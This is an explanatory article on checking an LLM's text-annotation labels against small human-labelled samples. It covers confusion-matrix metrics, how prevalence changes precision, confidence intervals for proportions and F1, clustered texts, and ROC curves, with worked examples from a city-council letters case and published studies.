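# Validating LLM text annotations against human judgement on small samples

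## How an LLM's labels are compared with human labels

Text annotation means sorting texts into categories. A political scientist may want to know which of 50,000 speeches mention taxes, or a hospital which of its letters record a certain diagnosis. For a long time people did this by reading, with some help from keyword lists and from classifiers trained for each task. Since about 2023, many researchers have used a large language model (LLM) instead. An LLM is a program that continues a text with words it calculates to be likely, and it can sort texts if its instructions describe the categories. The category that a person or a model assigns to a text is its annotation, or label.

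Some of the model's labels will be wrong, and the usual check is to have people label a small part of the collection too. The texts that both people and the model have labelled form the validation sample. The human label is the reference label, which this check and the arithmetic below treat as correct by convention. People do disagree with one another, though, and Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, dispute that the human label should automatically be preferred to the model's.

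### The procedure

Comparing an LLM's labels with human labels starts with a codebook that defines what belongs in the category, what does not, and what to do with borderline cases. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) uses a rubric for how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, while preparing for it by reading all five assigned articles scores 2. Researchers often skip this step. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) examined 50 measurement tasks in 27 papers from leading journals, and in 29 of the tasks the concept was only a word or short phrase, such as "offensive". Neither the model nor the human labellers are then told where the category ends, so comparing their labels partly measures how similar their guesses are.

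Researchers then put the definition in the prompt, the written instructions for the model, usually with a closed list of permitted answers. They try the prompt on a few texts, read the cases where the model and the human annotators disagree, and revise it. With Fang and colleagues' first prompt, the model scored seven of ten conversations one point higher than the experts did and none lower. In justifying one of those seven scores, the model described the goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", although the rubric covered only whether the goal was specific. Revising the prompt eventually raised agreement from 0.22 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

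Researchers then draw a validation sample at random from the texts the model will label, and keep it separate from the texts they used while writing the prompt. Fang and colleagues advise balancing the sample across categories, so that a rare category does not end up with only two or three examples. Balancing helps measure how well the model labels the rare category, but it also changes the proportion of texts in each category, which affects precision (defined below). Sample sizes vary considerably; Desai and colleagues found one check that covered 50 of 68,000 posts.

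People then label the sample from the same codebook, preferably with more than one annotator and without seeing the model's answers. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a study of emotion and sentiment labels, two annotators instead saw the model's labels for 40 text fragments and corrected the ones they thought wrong. Their agreement with the model was between 70% and 80%. The researchers also tried blind labelling, then went back to correction. Agreement measured by correction is hard to compare with agreement measured blind, because an unsure annotator can leave the model's label unchanged.

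If the model's labels match the human labels closely enough, the model labels the remaining texts with nothing changed. In *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations, two authors independently labelled overlapping cases and discussed their disagreements. The team ran the "frozen" workflow on the full collections only after settling the codebook, prompts and output format. Freezing matters because the measured error rates apply only to one prompt and one version of a model. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models detect made-up references in scientific papers. Rewording the prompt changed the share of genuine references a model wrongly flagged by 10 to 37 percentage points. Even with the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged about 7% of genuine references in May 2026 and 15% in September.

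### The confusion matrix and its metrics

Take an invented case. A city council has thousands of letters from residents and wants to find the ones that report a broken street light. A model labels them all, and staff label a random 40 by hand. "Positive" here means only that a letter belongs to the category. The confusion matrix sorts the 40 letters by both labels:

| | Model: positive | Model: negative | Total |
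|---|---|---|---|
| **People: positive** | 8 true positives | 2 false negatives | 10 |
| **People: negative** | 3 false positives | 27 true negatives | 30 |
| **Total** | 11 | 29 | 40 |

All the usual metrics come from these four counts. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the standard definitions of these metrics.

| Metric | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
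|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (8 + 27) / 40 | 87.5% | What share of all the model's labels match the human ones? |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 8 / 10 | 80% | Of the letters that do report a broken light, what share does the model find? |
| Specificity | 27 / 30 | 90% | Of the letters that do not, what share does the model leave alone? |
| Precision | 8 / 11 | 73% | When the model flags a letter, how often is it right? |
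| F1 | 16 / (16 + 3 + 2) | 0.76 | How good are precision and sensitivity taken together? |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.875 − 0.6125) / (1 − 0.6125) | 0.68 | How far does agreement exceed what chance would give? |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. A model with a precision of 100% and a sensitivity of 10% has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55. You can't tell from F1 alone which of the two is low. F1 also ignores true negatives, which Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, consider a disqualifying fault when the aim is to measure how common something is. If the table held 2,700 true negatives instead of 27, specificity would rise to 99.9% and F1 would still be 0.76.

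Kappa adjusts agreement for chance. People labelled 25% of the letters positive and the model labelled 27.5% positive. If the model had assigned its labels at random at that rate, both would have labelled about 6.9% of letters positive (0.25 × 0.275) and about 54.4% negative (0.75 × 0.725), so they would have agreed on 61.25% by chance. The actual agreement was 87.5%, which is 26.25 percentage points above chance out of a possible 38.75, so kappa is 0.68. Swapping the people and the model does not change kappa, so researchers can use it without treating either set of labels as the truth.

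### Why accuracy misleads when one label dominates

If the council replaced the model with a program that labels every letter negative, accuracy on the 40 letters would be 75%. If only two of the letters had reported a broken light, the program's accuracy would be 95%, higher than the model's 87.5%, even though it would find neither report. The other metrics show this failure, because sensitivity and kappa are both zero and precision is undefined when the program never flags a letter.

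Human labellers can also agree on most texts and still score low on measures that correct for chance agreement. Nakamura and colleagues had three doctoral students independently label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the four studies where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, the students agreed on more than 85% of texts, yet Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two labellers) was below 0.45. In one of these studies, about commercial issues, agreement was 90% and alpha was 0.37. A low alpha does not prove that the labelling was poor, because when positives are this rare, chance agreement is very high and changing one label in 100 can change alpha substantially. Percent agreement is nonetheless one of the measures that Desai and colleagues found most often in published work. Reporting sensitivity and specificity together avoids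 the problem, because sensitivity is calculated only from the positive texts and specificity only from the negative ones.

### How precision depends on prevalence

Prevalence is the true share of positives in the whole collection. Precision changes with prevalence even if the model behaves in exactly the same way, because the flagged texts include both positives and negatives.

The flagged texts that deserve it make up a share of the collection equal to sensitivity × prevalence. The ones flagged by mistake make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

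precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Precision and kappa are lower when few texts are positive than when half are, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity labels 1,000 texts, half of them positive, it correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags 50, so precision is 90%. If only 5% are positive, it correctly flags 45 of the 50 positives but wrongly flags 95 of the 950 negatives, so precision is 45 out of 140, or about 32%. At 1% prevalence, precision would be about 8%. Kappa falls from 0.80 at 50% prevalence to 0.43 at 5%.

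When a category is rare, a few points of specificity can matter more than a large gain in sensitivity, as a study by Kim and colleagues shows. In their main test set, where 54% of the references were faulty, Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 47.6% of the faulty references and 5.0% of the genuine ones, a precision of about 92%. The researchers take 2% as a realistic share of faulty references in conference submissions. At that share, Gemini's precision would drop to about 16%, so roughly five flags in six would be false accusations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged nearly twice as many of the faulty references (91.6%) but also 16.1% of the genuine ones, so at 2% its precision would be about 10%.

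Precision measured on a deliberately balanced sample applies to a collection in which half the texts are positive. To get the precision for the real collection, a researcher has to calculate it from sensitivity, specificity and an estimate of the real prevalence.

### Three purposes of a check

Which metric matters, and how good it has to be, depends on what the check is for.

The comparison is often meant to decide whether to use the model at all. Fang and colleagues advise setting the required level of agreement beforehand, based on how the labels will be used. If council staff will read every flagged letter anyway, they can tolerate low precision but not low sensitivity, because nobody will read the letters the model missed. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a blinded annotator labelled 300 texts that a model had already searched for diagnoses. The model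 had missed none of the positives, but 19 of its 51 positive verdicts (37%) were wrong. Since the errors were all false positives, an annotator reread the positive verdicts that rested on symptoms alone and, among those for generated texts, overturned 890 of 1,084. A model with this error pattern can still be useful, but only if someone checks its positive verdicts.

Another purpose is **to choose between prompts or models**. The ranking of the candidates matters more than their exact scores, but the winner's score tends to overstate its quality. If several prompts are equally good, the one that scores highest does so by chance, because it happened to suit these particular texts. Fang and colleagues call this the winner's curse and recommend dividing the human-labelled texts into three parts: 10–20% for writing prompts, 40–60% for choosing among them, and 20–30% set aside for the final measurement.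 With 40 texts, that leaves only 8 to 12 for the final measurement, too few for a reliable result.

The choice of judge also depends on the metric. Collot and colleagues, at Meta, compare two LLM judges (language models that grade the outputs of other models) on 1,000 outputs, of which 8.3% broke a rule. Judge A had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 85%, and judge B had 57% and 92%. Judge B has the higher accuracy and F1, but the researchers prefer judge A because they want to compare how often different models break the rule. With an imperfect judge, the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.61 for judge A and 0.49 for judge B. Their argument holds for that task. A team that has to read every flagged output might reasonably choose judge B, because 41% of its flags are correct, compared with 32% of judge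 A's.

The remaining purpose is to estimate a quantity for the whole collection, such as the share of letters about street lights. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that counting the model's positive labels generally gives a biased estimate. For example, Judge A flagged 19.6% of the outputs when the true share was 8.3%.

A correct total does not prove that the individual labels are correct. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had Zephyr, a small, older model, label 500 tweets for hate speech. Zephyr's estimate of 43.0% hateful tweets matched the true figure exactly, but it had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. The two kinds of error cancelled out because each affected about 68 tweets. In a collection where 10% of tweets were hateful, the same error rates would produce an estimate of about 28%.

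### Sampling error and confidence intervals

The percentages in the street-light example all come from one sample of 40 letters. Another random sample of 40 might have contained seven or thirteen reports of broken lights, and the model might have missed none or four of them. This variation from one sample to the next is called sampling error, and it arises even when nobody makes a mistake.

A confidence interval expresses the size of the sampling error as a range around the result. If researchers repeated the comparison of LLM and human labels many times, each with a new random sample, they could calculate a 95% interval from every sample. On average, 19 out of 20 of these intervals would contain the true value, according to the UK's Office for National Statistics. The 95% describes how the method performs over many samples, so nobody can tell from a single interval whether it is one of the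 19.

The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes such intervals with its survey estimates and warns in *Sampling errors and confidence intervals* that they do not capture measurement error or bias from people not responding. The equivalent problems with text labels are mistakes in the reference labels and a convenience sample, such as one taken from the most recent letters. Either can shift the result without widening the interval.

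Researchers often leave out the interval. In an informal search of journal articles that reported such metrics for language models, Anglin found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty. HSE has stricter rules for its own estimates of how common an illness or injury is. If an estimate is based on fewer than 30 sampled cases, HSE prefers that the interval be quoted rather than the estimate, and if there are fewer than 20, it publishes nothing. Those rules are for surveys of workers, not text labels, but the 80% sensitivity in the street-light example is based on only ten letters, and one more miss would have lowered it to 70%.

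## What a few dozen labels say about sensitivity and specificity

Of the council's 40 letters, 10 count towards sensitivity, 30 towards specificity and 11 towards precision. Labelling another letter makes a metric more certain only if the letter counts towards that metric, and when a category is rare, very few letters may count towards sensitivity. If 5% of the council's letters reported a broken light, a random sample of 40 would contain two of them on average. About one sample in eight would contain none, making sensitivity impossible to calculate.

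The uncertainty matters because the model will go on to label letters that nobody has checked. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a set of recommendations for testing LLMs that select studies for systematic reviews, points out that sampling error is meaningless when people have labelled every abstract in a review. The researchers then know exactly how many abstracts the model got wrong. They need a confidence interval when they label only a random subset and use the result to decide whether the model can handle the rest.

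### Four intervals for a proportion

Sensitivity and specificity are both proportions: the model gets x texts right out of n, and the observed share is p = x/n. The usual textbook interval, the Wald interval, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A standard error is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 95% of results lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The model found 8 of the 10 positive letters, so the Wald interval for its sensitivity runs from 55% to 105%, although sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. If it had found all ten, p(1 − p) would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%, even though ten letters are too few to establish the sensitivity exactly.

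Both faults arise because the formula estimates the standard error from the observed share, which in a small sample may be far from the true one. The Wilson interval works the other way round. For each possible true value, it uses the standard error that samples would have if that value were correct, and it includes the value if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. If the true sensitivity were 50%, the standard error for ten letters would be 15.8 percentage points. The observed 80% would then be 1.90 standard errors away, so 50% stays in. If the true sensitivity were 95%, the standard error would be only 6.9 points and 80% would be 2.18 standard errors away, so 95% drops out. Solving for the two end points gives a formula:

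(x + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 / (n + 3.84) × √(np(1 − p) + 0.96)

The constants all come from 1.96², which is 3.84. The interval for 8 out of 10 is centred on 72% rather than 80% because the formula in effect adds about four imaginary letters, half found and half missed. These shift the centre a good deal when there are ten real letters, but hardly at all when there are a thousand.

The Agresti–Coull interval applies the same idea more simply, by adding two successes and two failures to the real counts and then using the Wald formula. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal distribution. It excludes a possible true value only if, under that value, either a result at least as high as the observed one or a result at least as low would have less than a 2.5% chance.

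| Method | Sensitivity (8 of 10) | Specificity (27 of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 55% to 105% | 79% to 101% |
| Wilson | 49% to 94% | 74% to 97% |
| Agresti–Coull | 48% to 95% | 73% to 97% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 44% to 97% | 73% to 98% |

The last three methods give sensitivity intervals that differ by only a few points, which is small compared with their widths of at least 45 points. The council's model may find anywhere from half to nearly all of the reports of broken lights.

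### A judge checked on four negatives

In a study of computer code, only four of the 40 human labels counted towards the metric that mattered most. When two programmers change the same lines of a program in different ways, the software that combines their work reports a merge conflict, and someone has to decide what the merged code should be. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, Shen (2026) had two LLMs resolve such conflicts and used LLM judges to grade the resolutions. One judge had to decide whether a resolution was reasonable using only the original code and the two edited versions, without seeing the developers' final code.

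This judge was checked on a blind sample of 40 human-labelled items. Shen treats only 20 as a real test of correctness, because in those the two edits were compatible and a correct merge existed. People had labelled 16 of these resolutions acceptable and 4 unacceptable. The judge accepted 15 of the 16 and 2 of the 4. Shen reports accuracy, precision and recall; the specificity and Wilson intervals below are calculated from the counts.

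| Metric | Count | Estimate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17 of 20 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| Sensitivity | 15 of 16 | 94% | 72% to 99% |
| Precision | 15 of 17 | 88% | 66% to 97% |
| Specificity | 2 of 4 | 50% | 15% to 85% |

A program that always answered "acceptable" would have had an accuracy of 80%, one case out of 20 below the judge's 85%. It would also have had a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 80%, so none of the three published figures clearly distinguishes the judge from such a program.

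Specificity would distinguish the judge from a program that accepts everything, since the program's specificity would be zero. The judge rejected two bad resolutions, which is evidence that it does more than accept everything. But its specificity is still very uncertain, because the interval includes both 15% and 85%, and judges that far apart would be suitable for different uses.

Kappa is a middling 0.48, because chance agreement is 71% and the judge achieved only 14 of the possible 29 points above that. If the judge had rejected one more of the four bad resolutions, kappa would have been 0.69, which many researchers would accept. If it had rejected one fewer, kappa would have been 0.23, which most would call poor.

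Shen calls this judge supplementary and keeps it out of the main results, which is the right decision with so few negatives.

### What zero observed errors permits

The main results depend on another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did have access to the developers' own resolution and assessed whether the proposed one was equivalent. Shen compared its verdicts with 292 human labels. The judge accepted 117 of the 181 resolutions that people had labelled acceptable, a sensitivity of 65% (57% to 71%), and none of the 111 they had labelled unacceptable.

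A judge that makes no errors in 111 cases may still have an error rate above zero. If it wrongly accepts a share f of all bad resolutions, the chance that it makes no mistake in 111 independent cases is (1 − f)^111. That chance is 33% when f is 1%, so a judge with a 1% error rate would quite often produce a perfect record. The chance falls to 5% when f is 2.7%, so error rates above 2.7% are hard to reconcile with the result, though any lower rate remains possible.

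For samples of more than about 30, this limit is very close to 3 divided by n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons, who may take a run of operations without a complication as proof that the complication does not happen. The rule gives a one-sided limit, which leaves 5% on one side. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals leave 2.5% on each side, and both give an upper limit of 3.3% for 0 out of 111, compared with 2.7% from the rule.

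On a few dozen labels, a model can make no mistakes and still have a high error rate. If it makes no mistakes on ten negatives, its false positive rate could still be 26%. Even with no errors, a model has to label at least 35 negatives to bring the lower end of a Wilson interval for specificity above 90%.

Shen concludes from the 292 cases that "every acceptance [the judge] emits is trustworthy", and that the judge's acceptance rates are therefore lower bounds on how often the LLMs succeed. The counts give this some support, because a judge that misses a third of good resolutions and accepts at most 3% of bad ones will usually understate success. But "every" is too strong, for three separate reasons.

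How often the judge's acceptances are wrong depends partly on prevalence. People had found 62% of the 292 resolutions acceptable, and at that rate a judge with a 3% false positive rate would rarely be wrong when it accepted one. If only 20% of a weaker model's resolutions were acceptable, about 16% of the same judge's acceptances would be wrong.

The 292 resolutions also came from older merge tools, while the judge went on to grade resolutions written by LLMs. A judge can be strict with one kind of mistake and miss another. Shen ran an ordinary program over the LLMs' resolutions to look for broken code and found five cases. Three were not valid Java, and two declared the same thing twice. The judge had accepted four of the five. Four of the broken resolutions were for genuine conflicts. The judge accepted 56 resolutions of genuine conflicts in all, so at least three of those 56 (5%) were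 broken code.

In fairness, the judge saw only the disputed lines and had to compare their meaning, not check whether the whole file would run. Shen sensibly concludes that a conventional program should check the structure of code. But anyone who relied on the judge alone would have trusted those acceptances.

The last reason is that the 292 cases are not independent. In *ConflictBench*, Shen and Meng (2024) collected 180 conflicts from 180 Java projects, ran the same five merge tools on all of them, and agreed on the labels after independent inspection. One of the tools, AutoMerge, extends another, JDime, and produced identical output on all 69 conflicts that JDime resolved. In 22 of these, the output did not match the developers' version.

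So up to 22 of the 111 bad resolutions may be copies of others in the same sample. A judge that rejects one piece of code will almost certainly reject an identical copy, so the second rejection adds almost no information. Without the copies, 89 bad resolutions would remain and the upper limit would be 3.4%. Even those 89 include several attempts at the same conflict, and these attempts may be easy or hard to judge for the same reasons.

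### How often each interval contains the true value

A method can give a sensible-looking interval for one sample but miss the true value too often over repeated samples. Statisticians therefore compare methods by their coverage, the share of repeated samples in which the interval contains the true value.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage of the Wald interval and found that it varies erratically with sample size. When the true value is 50%, coverage is 95.1% with 17 cases but 90.4% with 18. It is still only 91.9% with 40, although that sample meets the usual textbook condition of at least five or ten expected successes and as many failures. Coverage can be lower even with a much larger sample. When the true value is 20%, it is 94.6% with 30 cases and 92.8% with 98.

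The jumps occur because counts are whole numbers. Ten letters allow only eleven possible results and so only eleven possible intervals. A small change in the true value or in the sample size can leave the true value just outside an interval that comes up often.

Brown and colleagues studied proportions in general. Anglin simulated the conditions people usually face when labelling texts, with few relevant cases and good performance. The true value was 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95%, and the number of relevant cases ranged from 10 to 250. For each combination, Anglin drew many samples, used every method to calculate an interval from each sample, and counted how many of the intervals contained the true value.

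The simulations included the bootstrap, which replaces the formula with resampling. A computer draws texts at random from the validation sample, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has drawn as many as the sample contains, and then recalculates the metric. After about 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Anglin also tested a corrected version, BCa, which adjusts for bias and skew, and a new version that adds one invented success and one invented failure before resampling.

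| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals in Anglin's simulations |
|---|---|
| Wald | Often below 90% with fewer than 50 cases and high performance; 66% with 20 cases and 40% with 10 when the true value is 95% |
| Plain bootstrap | Similar to Wald: 66% with 20 cases and 38% with 10 when the true value is 95% |
| BCa bootstrap | Better, but still too low with fewer than 50 cases at a true value of 90%, or fewer than 75 at 95% |
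| Wilson | Mostly within 2.5 points of 95%; at worst 89%, with 11 cases and a true value of 95% |
| Agresti–Coull | Never below 92.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | Always at least 95% |
| Bootstrap with one added success and failure | At or above 95% for all tested values |

If a model's true sensitivity is 95%, the chance that it finds all of ten positives is 0.95^10, or 60%. In each of those samples the Wald interval runs from 100% to 100% and misses the true value, which leaves the 40% in the first row. The plain bootstrap fails in the same samples, because resampling ten correct labels never produces an incorrect one. Both methods therefore work worst for good models, and when the bootstrap interval misses, the true performance is usually below it.

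*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports similar results from a separate set of simulations. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation behind the Wald interval.) The simulations drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 80,000 datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals performed well at every size.

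The Bayesian method starts by treating every sensitivity as equally likely, then updates on the counts. After 8 successes in 10, the middle 95% of the updated probability runs from 48% to 94%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

Bayesian analysis can also help researchers choose between two prompts. Suppose one prompt finds 8 of the 10 positives and another finds 9. If the two results are treated as independent, the probability that the second prompt has the higher sensitivity is about 71%, which makes it a reasonable choice but doesn't justify claiming that it is better. When both prompts have labelled the same texts, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired version of the analysis, which accounts for some texts being hard for both prompts and usually gives a narrower interval.

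All of this evidence is against the Wald interval, but there is less agreement about what should replace it. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or the Jeffreys interval, a close Bayesian relative, for 40 cases or fewer, and Agresti–Coull only above that. They describe Clopper–Pearson as "wastefully conservative". Anglin prefers Agresti–Coull throughout. Agresti–Coull is always at least as wide as Wilson, but its coverage drops less far in the worst cases, so the disagreement is about whether extra width or low coverage is the worse fault. For a few dozen texts, the choice will seldom change a decision. A researcher who has promised that coverage will never fall below 95% has to use Clopper–Pearson, and anyone else can use Wilson.

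### An interval for F1

None of the four formulas works for F1, because F1 is not a simple proportion. Researchers therefore usually use the bootstrap, and Anglin tested how well it works when only 10% of texts are positive. Anglin varied true precision and true sensitivity from 50% to 95% and sample size from 30 to 500 texts, with 1,000 samples for each combination.

With 30 to 100 texts, the coverage of the plain bootstrap rarely reached even 90%. A sample of 30 contains about three positives at that prevalence, so this is not surprising, but coverage was often still below 95% with 100 to 300 texts. The version with added counts was almost always at 95%. Applied to the street-light letters, it works like this:

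1. Take the four counts from the confusion matrix: 8 true positives, 3 false positives, 2 false negatives and 27 true negatives.
2. Add one invented letter to each cell, which gives 9, 4, 3 and 28, or 44 letters in all.
3. Draw 44 letters at random from these 44, putting each one back before drawing the next.
4. Calculate F1 from the letters drawn.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 2,000 times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

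The council's model had an F1 of 0.76, with an interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The invented letters lower the result slightly. They also ensure that no cell is empty, so resampling can produce mistakes that the real sample happened not to contain.

Adding more artificial successes and failures can make the interval less reliable. When Anglin added two of each for a single proportion, coverage sometimes fell as low as 25% with fewer than 50 cases and a true value of 90% or 95%, because the extra failures pulled the whole interval below the true value.

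Bowyer and colleagues use a similar method for F1. They also add one to each of the four counts, but then draw the four shares from a Bayesian probability distribution instead of resampling letters. In their simulations, this method kept its coverage in small samples, while the plain bootstrap's coverage was too low. Unlike Anglin's simulations, theirs were not limited to a rare category, so the plain bootstrap's weakness is not specific to one prevalence.

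### How many positives an estimate needs

Anglin also calculated how many relevant cases a researcher needs for an interval of a given width. The table shows the figures for 95% Agresti–Coull intervals. For sensitivity, a relevant case is a text that people labelled positive, and for specificity, it is a text they labelled negative.

| True value | Within 10 points | Within 7.5 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
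|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 140 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 80% | 61 | 108 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 69 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 48 | 93 | 314 |

To estimate a sensitivity of 90% within 5 points, a researcher needs about 145 positives. About a quarter of the letters in the council's collection are positive, so the researcher would have to label around 580 letters, and many more for rarer categories. A sample of 40 is enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% within 10 points only if all 40 texts are positive, which would leave no negatives for measuring specificity.

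The numbers get smaller down each column because results vary less when a model is nearly always right. Across each row, halving the width takes about four times as many cases, so the early labels narrow it the most. At a true value of 80%, going from 10 points to 7.5 takes 47 more positives, while going from 5 to 2.5 takes 738 more.

To use the table, researchers have to guess the value they are trying to measure. Someone who expects a sensitivity of 90%, collects 145 positives and then finds a sensitivity of 80% will have an interval of about 6.5 points either way instead of 5. It is safer to plan for a somewhat lower value than the one hoped for. Researchers who want to know whether the model works equally well for different groups, such as men's and women's letters, need the numbers in the table for each group separately.

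### Several texts by the same author

Everything so far assumes that each text is a separate test of the model, but several texts often come from the same person. One therapist may contribute hundreds of sentences to a set of transcripts, and one resident may write to the council every week. If the model misreads that resident's irony once, it will probably misread it again, so ten letters from one person are weaker evidence of how well the model performs than ten letters from ten people.

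Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which this grouping increases the variance (the square of the standard error). When every author contributes B texts, it is approximately:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in performance that lies between authors rather than within them. If the model does equally well on every author, ρ is zero and the design effect is 1. If it gets all of some authors' texts right and all of other authors' texts wrong, ρ is 1 and each author counts as a single case. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adjusts the standard error for test questions that share a passage of text, and describes the adjusted error as a "sliding scale" between these two extremes.

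Dividing the number of texts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose eight residents wrote five positive letters each, and the model labelled 36 of the 40 correctly. With a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × (5 − 1), or 1.4, so the 40 letters give about as much information as 29 independent ones.

Anglin recommends reducing the effective sample size further when there are few authors, because eight people give only a rough estimate of how much people differ. The correction multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t comes from Student's t distribution, which is wider than the normal distribution when samples are small. For eight authors t is 2.36 and the factor is 0.69, which leaves about 20 letters. The Wilson interval for the sensitivity of 90% widens from 77–96% to 70–97%.

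Even a correlation of 0.1 has a larger effect as the number of texts per author grows. Anglin simulated 2,000 people with 60 texts each and a model that was right 90% of the time on average, but more often for some people than for others (ρ of about 0.1). Samples contained 5 to 50 people, with either about three or about 30 texts from each. With about 30 texts per person, ordinary 95% Agresti–Coull intervals contained the true value only about 65% of the time. With both adjustments, the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

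The bootstrap needs a similar change, and there are two ways to make it. A cluster bootstrap draws authors at random and keeps all of their texts. A hierarchical bootstrap draws authors and then draws from each author's texts, so it allows for chance at both levels. In each case Anglin adds one invented author with one success and one failure.

With 20 people and about 30 texts each, coverage was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap. With about three texts each, the cluster bootstrap did well enough and gave narrower intervals, so Anglin recommends it when each person contributes only a few texts. With more texts per person, the adjusted formulas are the better choice, and the hierarchical bootstrap is better for metrics such as F1 that have no formula.

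Bowyer and colleagues are more pessimistic about formulas for grouped data. In their simulations of small samples, only a Bayesian model that included the groups had correct coverage. The ordinary Wald interval did not, even with standard errors adjusted for groups. These results are compatible with Anglin's, because the Wilson intervals that Bowyer and colleagues tested ignored the grouping, and the adjusted Wald interval also had too little coverage in Anglin's simulations.

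All these adjustments need a value for ρ, which a small sample estimates poorly. Anglin notes that text researchers would benefit from published benchmarks like those that help education researchers plan classroom studies. When a model has made no errors, the data contain no information about ρ. This is true of Shen's 111 correctly rejected merges, where several tools' attempts at the same conflict form a group, like letters by the same author. If each conflict had contributed two of the 111 and ρ were 0.5, they would be equivalent to 74 independent cases, and the upper limit on the false positive rate would rise from about 3% to about 4%.

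Drawing texts at random from the whole collection, instead of choosing people first and then taking their texts, can mostly remove the problem. When Anglin drew 1,200 texts this way from a simulated collection of 120,000, each person in the sample contributed fewer than three texts on average, and the unadjusted intervals had about 95% coverage. A council that draws letters at random from thousands of residents is in a similar position.

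If a team can recruit only a limited number of people, adding people helps more than collecting more texts from each person. With 400 relevant texts, a ρ of 0.1 and a true sensitivity or specificity of 90%, Anglin's interval is ±4.3 percentage points if 40 people contribute 10 texts each, and ±9.3 points if eight people contribute 50 each.

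## ROC curves and the area under them on small samples

A model that flags letters more readily finds more of the letters about broken street lights but also raises more false alarms. If it gives each letter a score, such as the probability that the letter belongs to the category, researchers can choose the cut-off above which a letter counts as positive. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate (1 − specificity) on the horizontal axis for every cut-off. Perfect scores give a curve through the top left corner and an area under the curve (AUC) of 1. Random scores follow the diagonal on average and give an AUC of about 0.5.

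Prevalence affects neither axis of a ROC curve, so AUC carries over fairly well from one collection to another. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, compared 18 metrics across 156 data scenarios and found that AUC varied least as prevalence changed.

### When the model only answers yes or no

Many LLM annotators return a label without a score. If the council's model does this, its sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90% give only a single point on the ROC plot. Software can draw a curve by joining that point to the bottom left and top right corners, and the area under those two lines is (0.80 + 0.90) / 2, or 0.85. This is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which Li lists as balanced accuracy. A model with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 75% would also get 0.85, although it would give the council fewer missed cases and more false alarms.

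A one-point area is also too low to compare with an AUC from real scores, so comparing one model's yes/no labels with another model's scores puts the first model at a disadvantage. If a model with the council's sensitivity and specificity had scores behind its labels, and those scores followed two normal distributions of equal spread, one for positives and one for negatives, its AUC would be about 0.93.

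### Where a score can come from

An LLM computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probabilities of the tokens that mean "yes" and divide by the total for "yes" and "no". If "yes" has 60% and "no" has 20%, the score is 0.75. They describe the yes-or-no answer alone as a "one-bit degradation" of this score.

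Scores based on token probabilities rarely tie, but researchers often can't get them. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) ran 19 LLMs on 18 labelling tasks through online services, none of which returned usable token probabilities.

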